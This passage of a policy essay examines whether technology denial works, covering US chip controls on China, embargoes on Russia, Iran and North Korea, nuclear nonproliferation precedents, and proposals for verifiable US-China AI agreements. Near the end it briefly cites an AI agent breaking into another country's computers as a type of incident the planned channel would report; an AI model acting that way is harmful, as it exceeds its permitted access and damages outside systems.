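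The difference is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks, and the method behind it is rough. Jin and colleagues separated the two countries by time of day, counting everything before about six in the evening as Chinese. If the times are in UTC, as they are in GitHub's public logs, the Chinese group includes most of the European working day. DeepSeek also released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's export rule, so developers may have been responding to the model.

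Jin and colleagues also find that after October 2022 Chinese researchers published more papers, relative to Americans, on doing AI with less computing power. But they measure the gap between the numbers of Chinese and American papers, which would also widen if Chinese researchers were publishing more AI papers of every kind, as they were. The figures therefore don't show how much of the shift the controls caused. It is still plausible that the controls pushed Chinese researchers towards efficient methods, since a company short of chips has good reason to look for them, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the slower H800.

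### What China would have done anyway

Chen and Esposito's *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about claims that the controls made China self-reliant. They matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with the papers in which those phrases had appeared. In 2000, 1 per cent of the matches were with papers from China and 32 per cent with papers from the United States. By 2025 China's share was 26 per cent and America's 17 per cent. China's share overtook America's in 2021, a year before the chip controls.

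China also originates more of the ideas. Among phrases less than ten years old, the share that first appeared in Chinese papers rose from 7 to 46 per cent over the same period. Older ideas still come mostly from abroad. By 2025 Chinese patents in AI and semiconductors drew more on Chinese science than on American, though American science still led slightly in high-performance computing. The study shows a long, steady trend that would probably have continued without the controls. But it measures published knowledge, which the chip rules barely restrict, so it can't show that China is close to making the machines and chips it lacks.

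Chinese chip policy has a similar history. In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel chips for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. China's next record-holder, the Sunway TaihuLight of 2016, used Chinese processors. As with India's PARAM, the refusal does not fully explain this, because Chinese engineers had already built a smaller machine with their own processors in 2011. Huawei launched its first large AI chip in 2019, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022.

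Even this history does not show what China would have done without American restrictions. The United States began restricting the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, so the five-year plan of 2021 and the second round of the chip fund were partly responses to American pressure. Only the policies of 2014 and 2015 clearly predate these restrictions, and by then officials already wanted to replace most imported components.

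The Chinese government had called for self-reliance but had not persuaded Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. According to the article on SoylentNews, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had been as high as 95 per cent. Companies bought Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with software that programmers knew. The controls gave these companies their own reason to want a Chinese supplier. Caixin Global (2025) credits the controls with spurring Huawei and Cambricon to develop more chips.

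The controls therefore brought Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win, but also took away their best way of making chips. TSMC made Huawei's AI chips until new American rules stopped it in 2020, and SMIC still can't match TSMC. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have better chips and a much smaller share of the market. So far, the lost production capacity has hurt China more than the extra customers have helped. That may change in the long run, because manufacturers learn from large orders, but it depends on how soon Chinese factories catch up.

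### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The chip controls on China leave most trade open, while Russia, Iran and North Korea face embargoes that cover far more goods. All three embargoed governments still support AI work. An embargo on chips does not stop them from downloading open models, and the smaller models run on a few ordinary graphics cards.

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019. The United States and its allies stopped supplying it with advanced chips after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the government continued the strategy and revised it two years later. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have both built large language models. Their main supercomputers use Nvidia chips bought before the invasion, and middlemen have since brought in some newer ones. Russia can't make substitutes, because its processor designers had relied on TSMC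 to manufacture their chips. Around the start of 2025, President Putin told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI.

The embargo has done less to keep AI off the battlefield. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers made for robots, in Russian attack drones. A drone needs only one cheap, pocket-sized module, while a large model needs thousands of expensive chips in one place. Many kinds of American semiconductors were still reaching Russian weapons makers two years into the war. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines how the US government enforced its export controls. Russia's experience suggests that an embargo can hold back a country's largest models while doing little to limit its weapons.

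Ali Khamenei said in 2021 that Iran should be among the world's top ten countries in AI. The government approved a national strategy in 2024. In March 2025 it showed a prototype of a national AI platform, which is based on open models and can work when the country is cut off from the internet. That suits a government that expects sanctions and often shuts down the internet itself. The government also uses facial recognition to find women who break the dress code, which needs far less computing power than a large language model. For some work, Iranians have used American services. In 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian influence operation had used to write articles about the US election.

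The UN has banned North Korea from importing nearly all machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, since December 2017. Its universities still publish research on machine learning, including work on war games and the safety of nuclear reactors. In March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI. Published papers and state media show what interests the government, but they are poor evidence of what its systems can do or how many chips it has, so outsiders cannot tell how much the embargo has held back its AI work. Some of North Korea's most profitable uses of AI rely on models that run in American data centres. Anthropic has caught North Korean workers using its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, and their wages earn the government foreign currency.

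## Whether denial must also address the reasons for a programme

The governments in these cases wanted different things and depended to different degrees on the country pressuring them. Only some had a promise of what they would get if they complied. The last three rows of the table concern computers and AI rather than nuclear weapons.

| Case | Main motive | Dependence on the country applying pressure | Stage when pressure came | Promise in return | Outcome |
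|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Fear of losing its ally | High | Buying a plutonium plant | Loans, fuel and the alliance would continue | Gave up the plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Fear of losing its ally | High | Laboratory work | Reactor fuel would continue | Stopped in 1977, resumed, ended in 1988 |
| Pakistan | Fear of India | High, but Washington also needed Pakistan | Before and during enrichment | Aid, if it did not test | Built a bomb, tested in 1998 |
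| South Africa | Fear of Soviet-backed forces (disputed) | Moderate | While building | None that covered apartheid sanctions | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Iraq | Regional rivalry | Low | After defeat in war | End of sanctions, later ruled out in practice | Disarmed, overthrown in 2003 |
| Libya | Status and protection | Low, except for oil equipment | Early | Sanctions relief, no attempt to remove Gaddafi | Disarmed in 2003, overthrown in 2011 |
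| North Korea | Regime survival | Low | After it had separated plutonium | Several, all easy to reverse | About 60 warheads |
| Iran | An option on a bomb, to protect the regime | Low since 1979 | During enrichment | Sanctions relief in 2015, withdrawn in 2018 | No bomb, two wars |
| Soviet computers | Military and industrial parity | Low | Throughout | None | Fell behind, carried on |
| Indian supercomputers | Science and self-reliance | Moderate | Before it had its own machine | A smaller Cray, under supervision | Built its own |
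| Chinese AI | Growth, security, independence | High for chips, but falling | Programme already large | None | About six months behind, carrying on |

Four governments gave up nuclear weapons programmes under outside pressure. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States, Iraq had just lost a war, and Libya had negotiated a promise in exchange. Iran also received a promise when it accepted limits in 2015. Export controls alone did not persuade any government in the table to stop.

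Neither dependence on the United States nor a promise from it was always enough to stop a programme. Pakistan relied on American aid and North Korea received several promises, but both built nuclear weapons. The two conditions also overlap, because a dependent ally usually finds it easier to believe that Washington will leave it alone once it complies. Eleven well-known cases aren't enough to separate these causes, but research on threats and promises helps to explain the pattern.

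### Why a credible threat can fail

Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the count. The usual explanations for failure are that the target thought the threat was a bluff or that it could bear the pain. Pauly adds that the target may expect to suffer whether or not it complies, as Iraq illustrates.

In his account of the assurance dilemma, the steps a government takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise not to punish a state that complies less believable. Suppose a ruler would lose 30 by giving up a programme and 40 from sanctions. He gives up the programme if he is sure this will end the sanctions. If he sees a 30 per cent chance that they will stay anyway, giving in avoids an average loss of only 28 (40 × 0.7), which is less than the 30 he would lose, so he carries on.

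The other side could raise the cost of the sanctions to 60. But it might have to pass new laws and recruit allies, whose consent it would then need to lift the sanctions. If the ruler now sees a 60 per cent chance that the sanctions will stay even if he gives in, giving in saves him 24 on average (60 × 0.4). The sanctions would be 50 per cent harsher but less likely to make him give in.

A state may doubt that concessions will bring sanctions relief, partly because the sanctioning state's allies or legislature may block it. In 2017, for example, the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A state may also fear that a concession will reveal secrets that lead to new demands. Iraq and Libya both disclosed the most when they thought their opponents already knew their secrets, and Pauly recommends showing the target what is already known before asking it to confess.

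Adding demands also weakens a threat. If the ruler in the example also has a missile programme worth 25 to him, and the sanctions will end only when he gives up both programmes, he loses 55 by complying and 40 by refusing. He therefore keeps both, even if he fully trusts the promise to end the sanctions. If the other side tied sanctions worth 32 of the 40 to the nuclear programme and the other 8 to the missiles, he would give up the nuclear programme and keep the missiles.

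Pauly finds from South Africa's internal documents that its leaders refused to sign the NPT in the 1970s and 1980s because they did not expect signing to bring relief from sanctions over apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to keep the nuclear issue separate from apartheid until Congress passed comprehensive anti-apartheid sanctions in 1986.

A new dispute can have the same effect after a deal. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for the release of five detained Americans. Iran released them in September, and the money went to Qatar. In October Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it, so Iran lost the money even though it had released the prisoners as agreed.

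Pauly studied four of at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop a nuclear programme. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, his concluding chapter, reports that targets usually gave way after a promise became more believable, rather than after a threat did. This suggests that promises matter, but governments also work harder on them when a deal is close, so a more believable promise may partly be a sign of coming agreement rather than its cause. Iran halted weapons work in 2003 although nobody had offered it an assurance. This is only a partial exception, because Iran kept the parts of its programme that it could more easily claim were not for weapons.

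The United States may find it especially hard to reassure weak countries because it is so strong. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a promise's credibility depends on both power and a reputation for restraint. In its survey experiments, a record of breaking past bargains made new promises less effective. Respondents considering an imaginary crisis have much less at stake than a ruler deciding whether to disarm, but the finding fits what Iranian and North Korean officials have said about American promises.

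### Whether security promises reduce proliferation

A promise to stop punishing a government is different from a promise to defend it. In the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly describes the first as "if you comply, I will not harm you" and the second as "I will defend you". Most research on proliferation is about promises to defend an ally.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber used a statistical analysis and a study of South Korea to show that states with a security guarantee were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Powerful states often give guarantees to allies that face serious threats, and these allies have more reason than most states to want a bomb. Simply comparing states that have a guarantee with states without one may therefore understate its effect.

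Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018), which studies West Germany, Japan, South Korea and several other allies, is more sceptical. It concludes that an alliance is better at preventing a programme than at ending one. American guarantees were more believable when US troops were stationed nearby. Once an ally had started a programme, its economic or technological reliance on the United States did more to stop it than anything else. South Korea's response to the delayed reactor loan is consistent with this.

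These findings are of limited use for Iran or North Korea, because the United States will not promise to defend either. It can promise not to attack them, but it would lose less by breaking that promise than by abandoning an ally. There is less systematic evidence on these promises, though Petrovics found that lasting offers of cooperation did the most to reverse programmes, which is encouraging.

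The best-known promises have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Pauly's concluding chapter also counts the bombing of Libya in 2011 and the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018 as broken assurances. Broken promises have made later bargains harder to reach, but not impossible. Iran signed its agreement four years after Gaddafi's death.

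### The argument for adding assurances to denial

Denial becomes less effective over time. Pakistan learned to make the parts it could not buy, and Kemp thinks nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge. If a government still wants the weapon when the controls stop working, they will only have delayed the problem. Changing what the government wants could have a longer-lasting effect.

Denial can also make the target more dangerous in the meantime. In 1941 the United States, which had supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil, cut it off. Japanese diplomats offered concessions in August and September. In Pauly's account, President Roosevelt replied with two more conditions and then, in November, with ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and that waiting would weaken them. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Pauly accepts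 that no theory of coercion fully explains a war begun by such a militaristic government. A shortage of chips is much less urgent than a shortage of fuel for a navy. But a government that expects to be cut off permanently has reason to act early, whether by attacking or by spending heavily on its own supply.

Promises of sanctions relief would be easier to believe if governments were better at delivering it. From 2009 to 2019, the US Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed. Pauly suggests giving a separate office the job of lifting sanctions, and putting time limits on them. A time limit would spare a president a political fight over relief, though a patient target could wait for the sanctions to expire. In his CNAS commentary, Miller suggests letting Congress vote to reject a nuclear deal when it is signed, as it can for civil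 nuclear agreements. A deal that survived the vote would be harder for a later Congress to undermine.

### The argument for denial alone

Denial does not require the target to trust anyone, which is a considerable advantage with governments that have heard many promises. The time it gains may also be enough if the government behind a programme falls, loses interest or becomes less hostile before the programme succeeds. CoCom never offered to lift its controls if the Soviet Union gave up its computer industry, and the West kept its lead until the Soviet Union collapsed. North Korea shows the risk of counting on such a change, since the same family still rules it.

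Some governments may not give up a weapons programme for any concession that other states would find acceptable, and Kim Jong Un's now seems to be one of them. Other states may also refuse to make a concession that could work. Separating nuclear sanctions from apartheid sanctions might have persuaded South Africa to sign the NPT sooner, but it would have meant easing the pressure over apartheid. Congress had good reason to refuse, even though refusing weakened the threat of sanctions over the nuclear programme.

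Deals can also reward states for breaking the rules. North Korea obtained fuel oil and the promise of two reactors after inspectors caught it hiding plutonium, while countries that had always complied got nothing comparable. A government might even start a programme to trade it away for concessions, and Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges in 2000 may have been partly a bargaining chip. This danger is limited, because a programme is expensive and can provoke an attack before anyone offers a deal.

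The target can break its promises too, as North Korea did with its secret enrichment work. Miller replies that the United States had by then repeatedly delayed the benefits it owed. Both sides had an excuse for cheating, so a new agreement would need small steps that each side could check.

Whether denial must also address a state's reasons for a programme depends mainly on how long the delay has to last. Denial is enough if the danger will pass in five years and controls can hold for ten. But if controls will hold for only five years and the rival will want the capability permanently, denial without a political settlement leaves the rival with its own supply. The country imposing controls can also use the delay to negotiate, but only if it is willing to give something up.

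### What the United States could promise China

The United States would first have to decide what it wanted China to do. It can't plausibly ask China to give up AI, because Beijing is counting on AI for economic growth. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations, but the same AI model can often serve both civilian and military purposes.

A narrower demand might be possible. China could agree not to train models above a certain size without safety tests, or to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control of those decisions. Neither demand would take away most of the economic value of AI. But China would probably insist on the same rules for American companies, and limits on their largest models would conflict with the American aim of staying ahead.

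Access to chips is the obvious thing to offer in return. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that it is worth less than Washington thinks, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and American policy changes too often for anyone to plan around it. Better algorithms have not made chips unimportant, since Chinese companies have spent heavily on renting and smuggling them. But China wants a reliable supply, which American licences do not provide, and Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s it was offered supports the argument that offering chips would win few concessions.

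Regular deliveries could make the promise more believable, because no later president can take back chips that have already arrived. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so both countries would have something to lose each year if the deal broke down, and neither would have to trust the other for long. The United States would run the risk that China uses the chips to catch up and then leaves the deal, while China would still depend on a supplier that could stop deliveries at any time.

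Congress could also overrule a president who promised China a steady supply of chips, and some of its members would want to. In April 2026, while the administration was relaxing some controls, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a set of bills on export controls.

China can apply pressure of its own by withholding rare earths and other critical minerals. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that after the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, the two governments were still working on American concerns about shortages of these minerals. South Korea had nothing similar to withhold in 1975. China's leverage makes threats against it riskier, but it also gives each government something to trade.

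A state may reject a deal that it thinks would preserve a rival's lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of why the plan failed. They conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the main powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

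### Trading chips for compliance

Some proposals would add a condition for access, which the chip controls now lack. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests allowing countries to import the most advanced chips only if they regulate their largest AI projects. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would certify their rules, and a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would cut off countries without a certificate. Belfield would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording it in a registry, then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips.

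He thinks the chip trade is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. His plan assumes that the best models will keep needing ever more computing power, and he says it would be much less useful if that changed.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", as Hatz summarises it, proposes that member countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and together withhold chips and other inputs from countries that stay out. The name comes from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied for peaceful use. A country could also misuse imported AI chips, and could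 do so faster because it would not need to build another plant first.

Under both proposals, a government would know what it must do to get chips and what would happen if it refused. They would probably work best on countries that import all their advanced chips and have no prospect of making them, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. These countries are in much the same position as South Korea was in the 1970s. The United States most needs the offer to work on China, but it would be weakest there because China has its own chip industry and has already accepted a shortage to protect it.

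Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced AI in a joint project with private companies. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. China could easily see the proposal as a second Baruch Plan, in which others accept limits while an American-led group moves ahead. Sharing the benefits might partly answer this objection, but only if China believed the sharing would continue once the project succeeded.

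### Whether restraint could be checked

An agreement on AI needs a way to catch cheats. The easiest is to look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Cloud companies also record who uses their chips and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can tell AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer trying to disguise the work.

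Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or limit computing. The ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant counter on each chip, are the least developed. He cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. During that time, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the counters everywhere.

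Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. China might suspect that an American chip contains a secret off switch, as its officials already seem to suspect of the H200. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching security processors from both sides to each AI chip. The two processors would do the same job, and the chip would lock if their answers differed. Neither country could then use its own processor to cheat unless the other's had the same flaw.

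Inspectors would take some finished chips apart to check them. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip when 1,000 had been altered (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only about a 10 per cent chance when 100 had been. This would protect reasonably well against a secret project that needs many thousands of chips, but poorly against the theft of a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie say might require tampering with just one device. The millions of ordinary AI chips already in use would also need to be registered or left to become obsolete.

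Limits on computing power become less useful as better algorithms get more out of each chip, so a lasting agreement might also have to restrict some research, which is harder to check than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every group working at that scale, but large-scale tests of a promising idea need more chips and are easier to detect.

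Scher, who works at an institute that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including resident auditors, interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers. He guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right about open research, we can infer little from the figure about a secret, government-backed project.

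China would face the same problem as Iraq if it declared its data centres. A Chinese company that opened its sites to inspectors might reveal smuggled Nvidia chips, and the United States could respond with new penalties. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would reduce the fear of penalties, although it would reward some of the smuggling. Without an amnesty, honest disclosure could leave China worse off than staying out of the agreement.

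The two countries could probably check limits on very large data centres now if both cooperated, but they could not reliably check a promise to stop improving AI. A workable deal would therefore have to cover large training projects and accept that some progress would continue undetected.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on fear rather than trade. They expect countries to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and seems about to succeed. Because data centres and power supplies are vulnerable to attack, each country would expect its own attempt to fail and would hold back. Hatz describes the idea, called Mutual Assured AI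 Malfunction, as an adaptation of the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This plan would limit both sides, because the United States would be as exposed as China. It doesn't require either government to give the other chips. But it still needs an assurance, because a country has reason to hold back only if it believes this will keep its data centres safe, and Iran was attacked even though it had stopped short of building a bomb.

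It would also be hard to tell when a country had crossed the line. Inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to superintelligence, and a company can train a more capable model for ordinary commercial reasons. A government might attack because it misread a rival's progress, or overlook the one project that mattered. Moving data centres underground or spreading them out would make sabotage harder, and a rival could take either step as a sign that the country meant to go ahead.

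### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about some of these dangers. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, and their negotiators discussed the subject during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After a second summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom notes that the announcement left out the starting date, which incidents would count and what each side would disclose.

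Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks this may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits.

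The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said by 11 November that the work had begun. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could eventually help them agree on what a dangerous model is, which any treaty or credible threat of sabotage would require. The tests would not let either country check the other's secret projects.

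The talks do not appear to link chip controls to Chinese conduct. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had advised discussing chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Keeping the issues separate is consistent with Pauly's advice to separate demands, and it may help the safety talks continue during a trade dispute. It also means that China cannot gain better access to chips by cooperating on safety. On 16 November, five days after the report of Bessent's remarks, the United States announced its new restrictions on renting chips abroad.
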